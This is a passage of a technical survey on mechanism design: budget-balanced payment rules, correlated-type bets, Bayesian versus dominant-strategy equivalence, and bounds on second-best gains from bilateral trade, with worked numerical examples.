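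For the sisters, suppose the first gets the house when their values tie. Under the Groves payments, she pays −0.25 on average after reporting 1 and 1.25 after reporting 3. The second sister receives 0.75 on average after reporting 1 and 0.25 after reporting 3. Both schedules have a mean of 0.5, and the formula gives these transfers:

| First sister's value | Second sister's value | House goes to | First pays second |
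|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | first | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | second | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | first | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | first | 1 |

Each sister still expects to gain 0.25 over keeping her half, whatever her value. But honesty is no longer a dominant strategy. If both values are 1, the second sister ends up with neither house nor money. If she had known the first sister's value, she would have claimed a value of 3 and bought the house for 0.5.

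Bei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets*, write out the version for $n$ agents. Let $m_i(t_i)$ be agent $i$'s average payment after reporting $t_i$, and let $\mu_i$ be the mean of $m_i$. If the mediator has a surplus on average, it first returns this to any one agent as a lump sum, so that the $\mu_i$ sum to zero. The new payments are

$$\tau_i(t)=m_i(t_i)-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\bigl(m_j(t_j)-\mu_j\bigr).$$

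When agent $j$ pays more than its mean, the other agents split the excess equally, and when it pays less, they make up the difference. These adjustments average zero for each of the other agents.

The general result comes from Börgers and Norman (2009), in *A note on budget balance under interim participation constraints*. They also interpret it in terms of the efficient allocation of risk. Risk-neutral agents do not mind carrying the fluctuations that the mediator's reserve used to absorb.

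The result explains why Cramton and colleagues, who required exact balance, found the same condition for dissolving partnerships that the feasibility test gives for average balance. It also makes the Bayesian linear program smaller when types are independent. With five agents and ten types each, a designer can replace 100,000 budget equations with one, and 500,000 payment variables with 50.

For fixed reports, a budget can also balance only on average over the mediator's lottery. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) shows that if a trade mechanism is truthful, voluntary and balanced on average over the lottery, the designer can make it voluntary and balanced at every outcome of the lottery without changing the probability of trade or the expected payments.

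### Why no money has to be burned

The conversion conflicts with one of Othman and Sandholm's findings. In some feasible instances, their program left money with the mediator, which they call burning money. With ten types per agent and independent normal priors, this happened in 155 of 5,000 instances, or about a tenth of the feasible ones.

The program's ban on paying the buyer or charging the seller, given above as the reason, looks like the culprit because the formula $P(b)+R(s)-E[P]$ can produce negative payments. However, the designer can multiply the two schedules instead of adding them. Raise every seller's average receipt by the mediator's average surplus, which leaves the seller's incentives alone and makes participation more attractive. Then let the buyer pay the seller

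$$\frac{P(b)\,R(s)}{E[P]},$$

where $R$ now includes the increase. This is never negative if $P$ and $R$ are not, and it has the right averages because $E[R]=E[P]$. It therefore satisfies every constraint in the program as Othman and Sandholm print it, and burns nothing.

So no feasible instance should have needed burning, with or without the restriction. The reported cases may come from numerical error in the solver, or from a difference between the printed program and the one actually run. Either way, these cases are not evidence that exact balance is harder than average balance.

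### The expected-externality mechanism

Economists found the best-known exactly balanced mechanism by a more direct route. Arrow published it in 1979, as did d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet (1979), in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*. For each agent, define

$$G_i(t_i)=E\Bigl[\sum_{j\ne i}v_j(\varphi(t);t_j)\,\Big|\,t_i\Bigr],$$

the average value of the efficient decision to everyone else when agent $i$ reports $t_i$. The mediator pays agent $i$ this amount, and the other agents fund it in equal parts:

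$$\tau_i(t)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}G_j(t_j)-G_i(t_i).$$

The payments sum to zero at every report. An agent's report affects its own $G_i$ but not its contributions to the others. If the others are honest, the agent therefore maximises its own expected value plus theirs. The efficient rule makes this total largest when the agent is honest too. The payments are Groves payments with each agent's effect on the others averaged over the others' types, hence the name "expected externality".

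Participation is the condition most likely to fail. Take the trade in which the buyer's value is 1 or 3 and the seller's cost is 0 or 2, with all types equally likely. A buyer with value 1 trades only when the seller's cost is 0, so the purchase costs the seller nothing. A buyer with value 3 always trades, which costs the seller 1 on average. A seller with cost 0 gives the buyer an average value of 2, and a seller with cost 2 gives the buyer an average of 1.5.

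| Type | $G_i$ | Average amount paid by buyer or received by seller | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, value 1 | 0 | 1.75 | −1.25 |
| Buyer, value 3 | −1 | 2.75 | 0.25 |
| Seller, cost 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Seller, cost 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |

A buyer with value 1 would rather stay out. A lump sum from the seller to the buyer would not affect whether they report honestly, but it would have to be at least 1.25 for this buyer to take part and at most 1 for a seller with cost 2 to take part. The gap of $\tfrac14$ is the amount by which the trade fails the feasibility test for Groves payments. When a trade passes that test, suitable lump sums make the expected-externality mechanism voluntary.

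Efficient, voluntary and exactly balanced trade is still possible here despite the gap. The expected-externality mechanism charges a buyer with value 3 on average only 1 more than a buyer with value 1, although reporting would stay truthful with a difference of 1.5. It also pays a seller with cost 0 on average 0.5 more than a seller with cost 2, although truthful reporting requires no difference. Charging the full 1.5 and paying both seller types the same on average, as the shortest-path payments do, turns the shortfall of $\tfrac14$ into a surplus of $\tfrac14$. If these payments are converted to balance at every report and the seller receives the surplus, for instance, the buyer pays 0.5 after reporting 1 and 2 after reporting 3, whatever the seller reports. No type expects to lose, although a buyer with value 1 pays even when there is no trade.

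If the agents can commit before they learn their types, interim IR is no longer required and the original mechanism is enough. *Balanced Bayesian Mechanisms* (d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet, 2004) gives research joint ventures, agreements to reduce pollution, and contracts between a firm and its suppliers as examples.

### Trading exact balance for dominant strategies

Conversion in the opposite direction, from BIC to DSIC, is also possible in some settings. Manelli and Vincent showed in 2010 that, for any BIC auction of a single item with private values, some DSIC auction gives every type the same expected utility as the original. Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues (2012), in *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation*, extended this to many other problems. They assume that types are independent and that each is a single number on which the agent's value for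 every decision depends linearly. Every BIC mechanism then has a DSIC counterpart with the same expected utility for every type and the same expected total value. If the BIC mechanism is interim IR, its DSIC counterpart is ex post IR.

Converting a BIC rule to an equivalent DSIC one may require changing the decisions at particular profiles. Suppose two bidders have independent values, uniform between 0 and 1, and a seller gives the item to the higher bidder only if the bids are within 0.3 of each other. Against a rival bid of 0.4, a bid of 0.6 wins but a bid of 0.8 does not, so no payments can make this rule DSIC. But a higher bid never lowers the average chance of winning, so suitable payments can make it BIC. The equivalent DSIC rule gives each bidder the item with a probability equal to their own value or 0.3, whichever is lower, regardless of the other's bid.

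Gershkov and colleagues find the new rule by choosing, from all rules with the same averages, the one whose probabilities vary least, as measured by a sum of squares. If a higher type had a worse chance than a lower type against some reports, it would need a better chance against others to keep its average up. Partly swapping the two types' decisions in both cases would keep the averages and reduce the variation, so the rule with the least variation has no such reversals.

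The two-by-two trade shows how the construction affects the budget. Its BIC mechanism uses prices of 1, 1.5 and 2 and balances the budget at every report. Applying the construction leaves the efficient decisions unchanged and gives the following payments.

| Value, cost | BIC price | DSIC: buyer pays | DSIC: seller receives | DSIC: mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3, 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
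| 3, 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each agent now faces a price that depends only on the other's report. Every type expects the same gain as before, and the mediator breaks even on average but loses 1 at $(3,0)$. The equivalence preserves only expected payments. It cannot also prevent deficits here, because the five constraints used earlier imply that every efficient, DSIC and ex post IR mechanism for this trade runs a deficit at some report. A designer can convert average balance into exact balance, or BIC into DSIC, but the first conversion may lose DSIC and the second may lose exact balance.

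The bridge example in Conitzer's thesis shows the same trade-off. The best BIC mechanism has an average net gain of 6.72, compared with 6.40 for the best DSIC mechanism. Under DSIC and ex post IR, the two agents could contribute up to 6.96 on average to an efficiently built bridge, which is more than its average cost of 4.56. The loss of 0.32 therefore comes entirely from requiring the contributions to cover the cost at every report.

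The equivalence can fail if types are correlated. Crémer and McLean gave an example in which a BIC auction captures the bidders' entire surplus but no DSIC auction can.

### What correlation changes

Correlation also breaks the conversion to exact balance, in two ways. First, when a buyer's beliefs about the seller depend on the buyer's own value, a liar and an honest buyer who make the same report expect different payments. Replacing the payments with an average that depends only on the report can therefore create an incentive to lie. Second, the other agents' adjustments no longer average zero for every type, so some types may prefer not to participate. These adjustments don't depend on the agent's own report, so they don't affect its incentive to report truthfully.

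Setting participation aside, D'Aspremont and colleagues prove that every BIC mechanism can be turned into an exactly balanced one if and only if a mediator can collect any total from the agents, however it varies with the profile, without giving anyone a reason to lie. This condition holds for nearly all priors with three or more agents, but with two agents it holds only if their types are independent.

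The condition holds, for example, if just one agent's beliefs do not depend on its type. That agent can absorb any imbalance in the budget, and the others compensate it by each paying an equal share of the average imbalance given its report. The absorbing agent expects to break even whatever it reports, and the others' shares do not depend on their own reports.

Correlation between types can also help the mediator. The bet on the seller's report that funded efficient trade with correlated types is one case of a general method due to Crémer and McLean, which attaches a bet on the others' reports to each report an agent can make. Honest agents break even on average, and liars expect to lose. Multiplying the stakes by a large enough number makes this loss greater than any gain from lying while honest agents still break even, so the mediator learns each agent's type at no expected cost.

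Such a bet exists for type $t_i$ exactly when its beliefs $P(\cdot\mid t_i)$ are not a weighted sum, with nonnegative weights, of the beliefs of the agent's other types. If they were such a sum, any bet that made all the other types lose on average would make type $t_i$ lose too. Otherwise, a hyperplane separates $P(\cdot\mid t_i)$ from the cone generated by the other types' beliefs, and its coefficients are the stakes of the bet.

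### Bets that balance among the agents

The mediator takes the other side of Crémer and McLean's bets, so the agents' payments do not balance at every report. If the agents have to bet with each other instead, whoever collects agent $i$'s losses may lie to make agent $i$ look dishonest. An agent whose report doesn't affect the bets could safely take the other side, but some of its types might expect to lose and refuse to participate.

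Kosenok and Severinov identify when there is a way out. Let $\beta_i(t)$ be what agent $i$ pays under the bets. The bets have to satisfy

$$
\begin{aligned}
\sum_i\beta_i(t)&=0 && \text{at every profile } t,\\
E[\beta_i(t_i,t_{-i})\mid t_i]&=0 && \text{for every honest type},\\
E[\beta_i(t_i',t_{-i})\mid t_i]&>0 && \text{for every lie } t_i'\ne t_i .
\end{aligned}
$$

Once such bets exist, the designer can have each agent pay its reported value for the decision and receive an equal share of the total. This balances the budget and gives every honest agent $W(t)/n$, which is not negative if the agents can always leave things as they are. These payments alone would give agents a reason to lie, but adding large enough bets makes lying unprofitable. Kosenok and Severinov prove that the designer can divide the expected gain among the agents and their types in any way, including giving all of it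 to one agent.

They show that these bets require Crémer and McLean's condition to hold for every agent and the prior to satisfy a condition they call identifiability. Suppose the reports follow some distribution $\kappa$ other than the prior. Identifiability requires that some agent $i$ makes some report $t_i$ with positive probability for which $i$'s lies alone could not produce the distribution of the others' reports given $t_i$. Formally, $\kappa(\cdot\mid t_i)$ must not be a nonnegative combination of the beliefs $P(\cdot\mid s)$ of agent $i$'s types $s$. When agent $i$ reports $t_i$, the mediator then knows that $i$ did not cause the departure from the prior by itself, and can pay $i$ out of the penalties on the others.

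Both conditions come from the dual of the system above. By Farkas' lemma, the system has no solution exactly when there are weights $b_i$ and $\lambda_i\ge 0$, with some $\lambda_i$ positive, such that

$$\kappa(t)=b_i(t_i)\,P(t_{-i}\mid t_i)+\sum_{s\ne t_i}\lambda_i(s,t_i)\,P(t_{-i}\mid s)$$

gives the same function $\kappa$ for every agent $i$. Here $\lambda_i(s,t_i)$ is the weight on the constraint that stops type $s$ from reporting $t_i$.

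Such weights rule out the bets. If we multiply each agent's bet by $\kappa(t)$ and sum over profiles, the honest terms vanish and the lies contribute positive amounts, so the total over all agents is positive, but balance requires it to be zero.

Adding a large multiple of the prior to $\kappa$, and the matching amounts to the $b_i$, makes all the weights nonnegative. After scaling, $\kappa$ is then a distribution of reports that every agent could have caused alone, so the mediator can't rule out any agent as the cause. If $\kappa$ differs from the prior, identifiability fails. If it equals the prior, some agent could lie without changing the distribution of reports, and Crémer and McLean's condition fails.

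When both conditions hold, agents can carry out any decision rule with a nonnegative expected total value under BIC, interim IR and exact balance. When either fails, Kosenok and Severinov construct values for which no mechanism can implement the efficient rule under these constraints, because the rents that some types must receive exceed the total gain. Other values may still allow an efficient mechanism, so the conditions are necessary only for a guarantee that covers all values.

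Almost every prior satisfies both conditions if there are at least three agents and no agent has more types than there are combinations of the other agents' types. With exactly three agents, at least one must also have three or more types. If all three have two types each, 88% of priors drawn uniformly are identifiable. With two agents who have the same number of types, identifiability always fails, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the trade between one buyer and one seller.

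In a market with two buyers and two sellers, Kosenok and Severinov start with independent types for which efficient trade would need a subsidy. They add a small probability $\delta$ to the profile where all four are eager to trade and subtract it from the profile where none is. Efficient, voluntary and exactly balanced trade then becomes possible, however small $\delta$ is.

### The price of relying on correlation

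A sudden jump from impossible to possible is a reason for suspicion, and the stakes of the bets show where it comes from. In the earlier trade with correlated types, a buyer with value 1 thought the two costs equally likely, while a buyer with value 3 gave cost 0 a probability of $\tfrac78$. A bet of $\tfrac73$ with the mediator was enough to deter the second buyer from claiming 1. If that probability is $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ instead, the bet has to be

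$$\frac{1+2\varepsilon}{2\varepsilon}.$$

This sum is 51 when the probability is 0.51 and 501 when it is 0.501, although the object is worth at most 3. Many buyers could not pay that much, and a buyer who was even slightly averse to risk would stay out. D'Aspremont and colleagues concede that mechanisms of this kind may require large side payments.

The bets also require the mediator to know each type's beliefs exactly. Suppose the stake is 51 and a buyer with value 1 believes that cost 0 has a probability of 0.51 instead of 0.50. An honest report now costs this buyer 1.02 on average, so the buyer refuses to take part. With independent types, an equally small error in the prior changes expected payments only slightly, because the mechanism doesn't multiply the error by a large stake.

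Kosenok and Severinov also assume that different types have different beliefs. They defend this assumption for firms bidding on mineral rights, where a firm learns from a survey both what the field is worth and what its rivals are likely to have found. The assumption is less plausible when values differ for personal reasons. Two buyers who value a painting differently may hold the same beliefs about the seller, and then a mechanism cannot use bets to distinguish them.

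Kosenok and Severinov cite McLean and Postlewaite's finding that small transfers are enough when the other agents' honest reports nearly reveal what each agent knows. That result does not require exact balance, however. The theorems on correlated types are more useful as evidence that the impossibility results depend on independent types than as a practical way around those results.

### Payment rules with unknown odds

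*Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (Odahara, 2026) keeps dominant strategies and balances the budget exactly by changing how agents evaluate payments. The designer publishes in advance a menu of payment rules and a procedure that will select one after the agents report, regardless of what they report. Agents know which rules are possible but not how likely each is. Odahara assumes that each agent judges a report by the worst payment it could lead to under any rule on the menu.

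In an example with three bidders, the bids are 9, 6 and 1, so a Vickrey auction would charge the first bidder 6.

| Payment rule | First bidder pays | Second bidder pays | Third bidder pays | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Rule A | 6 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Rule B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rule A always charges bidder 1 the Vickrey payment and divides the revenue between the other two. Rule B always charges bidders 2 and 3 their Vickrey payments and gives the revenue to bidder 1, which here cancels that bidder's payment. Both rules balance the budget for every list of bids. Each bidder's worst payment across the two rules is always the Vickrey payment, so a bidder who looks only at the worst case has the same incentive to bid honestly as in Vickrey's auction. No bidder pays more than the Vickrey payment under either rule, so participation remains voluntary.

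Two rules are enough to do this for any mechanism that never runs a deficit. The four heirs could therefore keep all 8 that Vickrey's auction collects, compared with 7 under Bailey–Cavallo refunds. The method does not help with the two-by-two trade under DSIC and ex post IR, because every efficient mechanism there runs a deficit at some report.

The result depends mostly on the assumption about how agents judge payments. If bidder 2 bids 8.90 instead of 6, the refund under rule A rises from 3 to 4.45 and nothing changes under rule B. A bidder who looks only at the worst case is indifferent, but one who thinks rule A might apply would rather exaggerate. Odahara acknowledges that a lie can do as well as the truth in the worst case and better under every other rule.

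The guarantee also weakens as agents learn each rule's probability of being selected. If they all know these probabilities exactly, and none is zero, the method works only for mechanisms that already balance. With partial knowledge it still works, but the transfers must grow as the uncertainty shrinks. Odahara therefore recommends it for settlements that happen once or irregularly, and regards ordinary refunds as more robust when the mediator may keep some of the money.

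## How much efficiency must be given up in trade

With independent types, a buyer and a seller often cannot trade efficiently under BIC, interim IR and a balanced budget. A designer who keeps these three requirements must then give up some trades. To find which trades are lost and how much they were worth, the designer makes the decision a variable again and maximises the expected gains from trade under these requirements.

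### The second-best program

Let $x(v,c)$ be the probability of trade when the buyer reports $v$ and the seller reports $c$. Myerson and Satterthwaite's test reduces the problem to

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & E\bigl[(v-c)\,x(v,c)\bigr]\\
\text{subject to}\quad & E\bigl[(\psi_B(v)-\psi_S(c))\,x(v,c)\bigr]\ \ge\ 0,
\end{aligned}
$$

where the buyer's average chance of trading must not fall with value and the seller's must not rise with cost. No payments appear because the test does not need them, and with independent types the designer can turn balance on average into exact balance at every report.

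Now put a multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$ on the budget constraint and move it into the objective, which becomes

$$E\Bigl[\bigl(v+\lambda\psi_B(v)-c-\lambda\psi_S(c)\bigr)\,x(v,c)\Bigr].$$

For a given $\lambda$, the designer wants every trade for which the bracket is positive. The buyer's term in it is

$$v+\lambda\psi_B(v)=(1+\lambda)\left[v-\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\cdot\frac{1-G(v)}{g(v)}\right],$$

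so the multiplier replaces each value with one that includes part of the correction for information rents, and it does the same for each cost. At $\lambda=0$ there is no correction and trade is efficient. As $\lambda$ grows, the rule approaches that of a broker who cares only about profit. If the corrected values do not rise with the true ones, the designer averages them over neighbouring types, a step that economists call ironing.

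Any $\lambda$ gives an upper bound on the second best, because the added term is never negative for a mechanism that runs no deficit. By strong duality, the lowest of these bounds equals the second best.

### Uniform values

If value and cost are both uniform between 0 and 1, then $\psi_B(v)=2v-1$ and $\psi_S(c)=2c$. The bracket is positive when $v-c$ exceeds $\lambda/(1+2\lambda)$, so the best rule requires a fixed gap $k$ between value and cost. The difference $d=v-c$ has density $1-d$ for $d$ between 0 and 1, which gives the mediator an average surplus of

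$$\int_k^1(2d-1)(1-d)\,dd=\frac{(4k-1)(1-k)^2}{6}.$$

The smallest gap that avoids a loss is therefore $\tfrac14$, with $\lambda=\tfrac12$. The gains are $\int_{1/4}^1 d(1-d)\,dd=\tfrac{9}{64}$, or $\tfrac{27}{32}$ (84.4%) of the first best of $\tfrac16$. The agents miss $\tfrac{7}{16}$ of the efficient trades, but only the least valuable ones.

Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium has the same gap, so two traders who play it reach the second best without a mediator. The multiplier is the amount that each extra unit of outside subsidy adds to the gains from trade. It starts at about one half and falls to zero as the gap closes.

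### The two-by-two trade

In the trade where the buyer's value is 1 or 3 and the seller's cost is 0 or 2, suppose the higher value and the lower cost each have probability 0.9. Efficient trade then fails the test $q+r \ge 3qr$, because with $q=r=0.9$ the left side is 1.8 and the right side is 2.43.

| Value, cost | Probability | Gain from trade | Effect on the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0 | 0.81 | 3 | 3 |
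| 1, 0 | 0.09 | 1 | −17 |
| 3, 2 | 0.09 | 1 | −17 |

The last column is $\psi_B(v)-\psi_S(c)$. Selling to a buyer with value 1 is expensive because buyers with value 3 are nine times as common. For each buyer with value 1, the mediator collects 1 but has to leave 2 more to each of nine buyers with value 3, for a net of $1-2\times9=-17$.

The trade at $(3,0)$ earns the mediator 2.43 on average, while the two marginal trades would cost 3.06 if they always took place. The mediator can therefore allow each of them with probability $2.43/3.06=\tfrac{27}{34}$, or about 79%. Total gains are then 2.573, or 98.6% of the possible 2.61. Setting $\lambda=\tfrac1{17}$ shows that no mechanism does better. Each marginal trade then has weight $1-\tfrac{17}{17}=0$, and the trade at $(3,0)$ has weight $3+\tfrac3{17}$, so total gains are at most $0.81\times\tfrac{54}{17}\approx2.573$.

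The prices of 1, 1.5 and 2 that supported efficient trade at $q=r=\tfrac12$ work here too. If the marginal trades always took place, a buyer with value 3 would gain 1.45 by reporting it truthfully and 1.80 by reporting a value of 1. With the lottery, both reports yield 1.43. The seller's incentives are symmetric.

A full subsidy would cost an outsider 0.63 and save trades worth only 0.037. For these four types with $q=r$, the loss is at most about 2% of the first best, although the subsidy required for efficiency approaches 1 as both probabilities approach 1.

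### Random offers

A simpler mechanism achieves some of the possible gains from trade without requiring a solution to the linear program. A coin toss picks one side to name a price, and the other side accepts or refuses. Nobody has to trade at a loss, and the buyer pays exactly what the seller receives. In the uniform case, a buyer with value $v$ does best by offering $v/2$, and the average gains are $\tfrac18$, or 75% of the first best. The average gains are the same when the seller names the price.

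Tossing a coin to decide who names the price protects against priors for which one side's offers lose much of the gains from trade. Suppose the seller's cost is certain to be 0, and the buyer's value is 10 with probability 0.11 and otherwise 1. A seller who names the price asks for 10, since the expected revenue of $0.11\times10=1.1$ exceeds the 1 earned by asking for 1. This loses 89% of the trades and 45% of the gains. A buyer who names the price offers 0 and always gets the object.

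Bei and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Brüstle, Cai, Wu and Zhao that the better of the two kinds of offer always achieves at least half of the second best. A guarantee for random offers against the first best was harder to prove. Liu and colleagues credit the first one to Deng, Mao, Sivan and Wang, who showed in 2022 that random offers keep at least $1/8.23$ of the first best, about 12%, under any independent priors. Fei raised this to $1/3.15$, about 32%, in the same year. Two papers from 2026 improved it to $1/\pi$ and then to $1/e$, about 37%. Shang and Chen constructed priors under which random offers keep less than 43.7%, so the exact guarantee is between about 37% and 43.7%.

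The second best is at least as good as random offers, so Fei's result implied that it also achieves at least 32% of the first best. Blumrosen and Mizrahi had found priors under which it achieves at most $2/e$, about 74%.

### A guarantee of one half

Liu and colleagues closed this gap in 2026. They proved that the second best is at least half of the first best for all independent priors on nonnegative numbers with finite expected gains, and that no larger share is guaranteed for all such priors.

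Rounding every cost up and every value down to a point on a fine grid replaces the priors with finite ones. If a trading rule passes the budget test on the grid, the designer can apply it to the original types by rounding their reports. The budget surplus stays the same, and each trade creates at least as much gain as calculated from the rounded numbers. The first best on the grid is lower than the original by at most twice the grid spacing. A share of the first best that is achievable on every grid is therefore achievable for all priors.

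By duality, it is then enough to find, for each $\lambda$, a trading rule whose gains plus $\lambda$ times its budget surplus come to at least half of the first best. The rule may run a deficit, and it may differ from one $\lambda$ to the next. After smoothing out irregular seller priors, Liu and colleagues fix the seller's prior and look for one rule that works whatever the buyer's prior is. They can do this because the amount by which a rule beats the target is a sum over buyer values, weighted by their probabilities. For a buyer with value $v$, the term in this sum is

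- $1+\lambda$ times the gains from that buyer's trades,
- minus $\lambda$ times the rents of the sellers and of that buyer,
- minus half of the efficient gains for that buyer.

None of these amounts depends on how likely each buyer value is, so if the term is nonnegative for every value, the bound holds for every buyer prior.

A greedy procedure builds the rule by taking the buyer values in increasing order. For each value, it first copies the trading probabilities from the previous value. If the new term is negative, it raises the probability of trade with the cheapest seller until the term reaches zero. If that probability reaches 1 first, it moves on to the next cheapest seller.

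In an example from the paper, $\lambda=1$ and the seller's cost is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

| Buyer's value | Trade with cost 0 | Trade with cost 1 | Trade with cost 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 9/16 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 31/32 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 11/32 | 0 |

For a buyer with value 2, efficient trade yields a gain of $0.1\times2+0.2\times1=0.4$, so the target is 0.2. Trade with the cheapest seller at probability $x$ contributes $2\times0.1\times2x=0.4x$. The buyer could instead claim a value of 1 and trade with probability $\tfrac14$, which creates a rent of $0.1\times\tfrac14=0.025$. Solving $0.4x-0.025=0.2$ gives $x=\tfrac9{16}$.

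The proof is difficult because every trade added for a low value increases the rent of all higher values, which makes the requirement at later steps stricter. The procedure could run out of sellers, or reach a seller whose virtual cost is so high that more trade would make the term worse. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues describe a seller prior by listing, for each cost, the ratio of the total probability of all lower costs to the probability of that cost. They suppose that the procedure fails for some prior and take the shortest list for which it fails. They then show that deleting the first positive ratio produces a shorter list that also fails, which is a contradiction.

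The share of one half comes from the requirement that the probability of trade with the cheapest seller not exceed 1. In the critical case, this probability must be the target share times a number that is below 2 but gets arbitrarily close to 2 as $\lambda$ grows. A target of one half therefore always keeps the probability below 1, but a higher target may not.

### Priors that lose half

To show that one half is the best possible guarantee, Liu and colleagues construct priors with two parameters, $\lambda$ and a small number $\varepsilon$. The buyer's value is at most 1, and

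$$\Pr(\text{value}>v)=\left(\frac{\lambda\varepsilon}{\lambda\varepsilon+(1+\lambda)v}\right)^{\lambda/(1+\lambda)}\qquad\text{for }0\le v<1,$$

with the remaining probability on a value of exactly 1. The seller's cost follows the mirror image, so most costs are close to 1 and a few are exactly 0.

For any value $v$ below the top value, the virtual value is $-\varepsilon-v/\lambda$, which is negative. Only trade between a buyer with value 1 and a seller with cost 0 adds money to the budget. A trade with just one of these two extreme types costs the budget little when $\lambda$ is large. A trade with neither costs the budget more than 1 and produces gains from trade of less than 1. The best mechanism therefore spends its whole budget surplus on trades that involve an extreme type and allows no other trades.

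As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the ratio of second best to first best approaches

$$\rho(\lambda)=\frac{1+\lambda}{\int_0^1\bigl[u(1-u)\bigr]^{-\lambda/(1+\lambda)}\,du}.$$

This is 0.637 for $\lambda=1$, 0.539 for $\lambda=3$ and 0.507 for $\lambda=9$, and it falls towards $\tfrac12$ as $\lambda$ grows. The order of the two limits matters, because if $\lambda$ goes to infinity first, the probability of a value above $v$ becomes $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon+v)$, and the second best then approaches the first best as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

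### Many goods and many agents

The greedy proof depends on ordering an agent's types from low to high, which is impossible when a buyer has separate values for several goods. Nobody has a useful general description of the second-best mechanism for such markets. In November 2026, Bergemann and colleagues proved without one that the one-half guarantee holds in markets with any number of buyers, sellers and possible trades, provided that types are independent across agents and that each agent's values or costs add up over its trades. One agent's values for different goods may be correlated in any way. The rules may forbid some combinations of trades, but if they allow a set of trades, they must also allow every subset of it.

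The proof shows that every feasible dual solution has a value of at least half the first best. The second best equals the smallest dual value, so it is also at least half the first best.

A dual solution puts a weight $\lambda$ on the budget and a weight $\alpha(v',v)$ on each constraint that stops an agent of type $v'$ from claiming $v$. For the payments to cancel, the weights have to form a flow. Each type $v$, with probability $f(v)$, receives $\lambda f(v)$ from a source plus whatever arrives from other types, and passes all of it on to the types it might claim to be or to non-participation. The virtual value of type $v$ for a trade is then

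$$\tilde v=v-\frac{1}{(1+\lambda)f(v)}\sum_{v'}\alpha(v',v)\,(v'-v),$$

and the dual value is $D=(1+\lambda)\,E[\tilde H]$, where $\tilde H$ is the largest total gain from allowed trades when virtual values and costs replace the true ones.

#### Recovering the true types

The proof next expresses each true value as an average of virtual values. It uses a Markov chain that starts at type $v$, jumps to each other type $v'$ at the rate $\alpha(v',v)/((1+\lambda)f(v))$, and continues in the same way from each new type. The chain stops at a random time drawn from the exponential distribution with mean 1. On average, the virtual value where it stops equals the true value of the starting type.

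The two-by-two trade with $q=r=0.9$ and $\lambda=\tfrac1{17}$ is a simple check. A buyer's virtual value is 0 for type 1 and 3 for type 3. The chain jumps from 1 to 3 at rate $\tfrac12$ and never leaves 3. Starting from 1, it jumps before it stops with probability $\tfrac13$, so the expected virtual value when it stops is $\tfrac23\times0+\tfrac13\times3=1$.

The largest total gain is a convex function of the gains from individual trades, so the largest total for the averaged virtual gains is at most the average of the largest totals. The first best is therefore at most the average of $\tilde H$ at the stopping points. But the dual value averages $\tilde H$ over the prior, and the chain may have made some types more likely than they are under the prior. The flow equations keep the probability of any type after time $\theta$ to at most $e^{\lambda\theta/(1+\lambda)}$ times its prior probability.

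With one buyer and one seller, who stop at times $\theta_B$ and $\theta_S$, this gives

$$\text{first best}\ \le\ \frac{E\bigl[e^{\lambda(\theta_B+\theta_S)/(1+\lambda)}\bigr]}{1+\lambda}\,D.$$

If the two times are independent, the fraction equals $1+\lambda$, which is useless when $\lambda$ is large. However, the recovery step only needs each time to be exponential by itself. Bergemann and colleagues therefore draw one number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and set $\theta_B=-\ln u$ and $\theta_S=-\ln(1-u)$, so that a long run for the buyer goes with a short one for the seller. The expectation becomes

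$$\int_0^1\bigl[u(1-u)\bigr]^{-\lambda/(1+\lambda)}\,du\ <\ \int_0^1\Bigl(u^{-\lambda/(1+\lambda)}+(1-u)^{-\lambda/(1+\lambda)}\Bigr)du=2(1+\lambda).$$

The inequality follows from multiplying the first integrand by $u+(1-u)=1$ and dropping the factors below 1. The first best is therefore less than $2D$. The same calculation shows that $D$ is at least $\rho(\lambda)$ times the first best, with the same $\rho$ as in the priors that lose half.

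In a larger market, multiplying one such factor for every agent would make the bound useless, so all buyers share one stopping time and all sellers share the other. Bergemann and colleagues take the best set of trades at the stopping points and keep a trade only if the buyer's and seller's types both match types newly drawn from the prior. They link the two draws so that matches are as frequent as the probability bounds allow. Whether a trade is kept depends on only one buyer and one seller, so the probability of keeping it doesn't shrink as the market grows. The remaining trades are allowed because any subset of an allowed set of trades is also allowed.

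A language model contributed to this proof. Bergemann and colleagues had made a conjecture about one buyer who wants one of several items from a single seller. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved it with the same factor of 2 after working for 30 hours. The human authors then worked out how far the argument extends and rewrote it.

### Matching markets, subsidies and restricted priors

Bei and colleagues independently reached one half for matching markets, where each buyer wants one item, each seller has one, and a network determines who can trade with whom. They start from the efficient matching and shrink the set of types for which each pair trades by random factors, shrinking one side more when they shrink the other less.

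They also calculate how much efficiency an outside subsidy can guarantee. If the mediator may lose up to a share $\delta$ of the first best on average, the guaranteed share of efficiency is the minimum of $\rho(\lambda)+\lambda\delta$ over $\lambda$. A subsidy of 1% of the first best raises the guarantee from 50% to 56.6%, and one of 10% raises it to about 73.5%. Only a subsidy equal to the first best guarantees full efficiency. Small subsidies help so much because the worst priors have large multipliers, whereas the multiplier in the uniform case is only $\tfrac12$.

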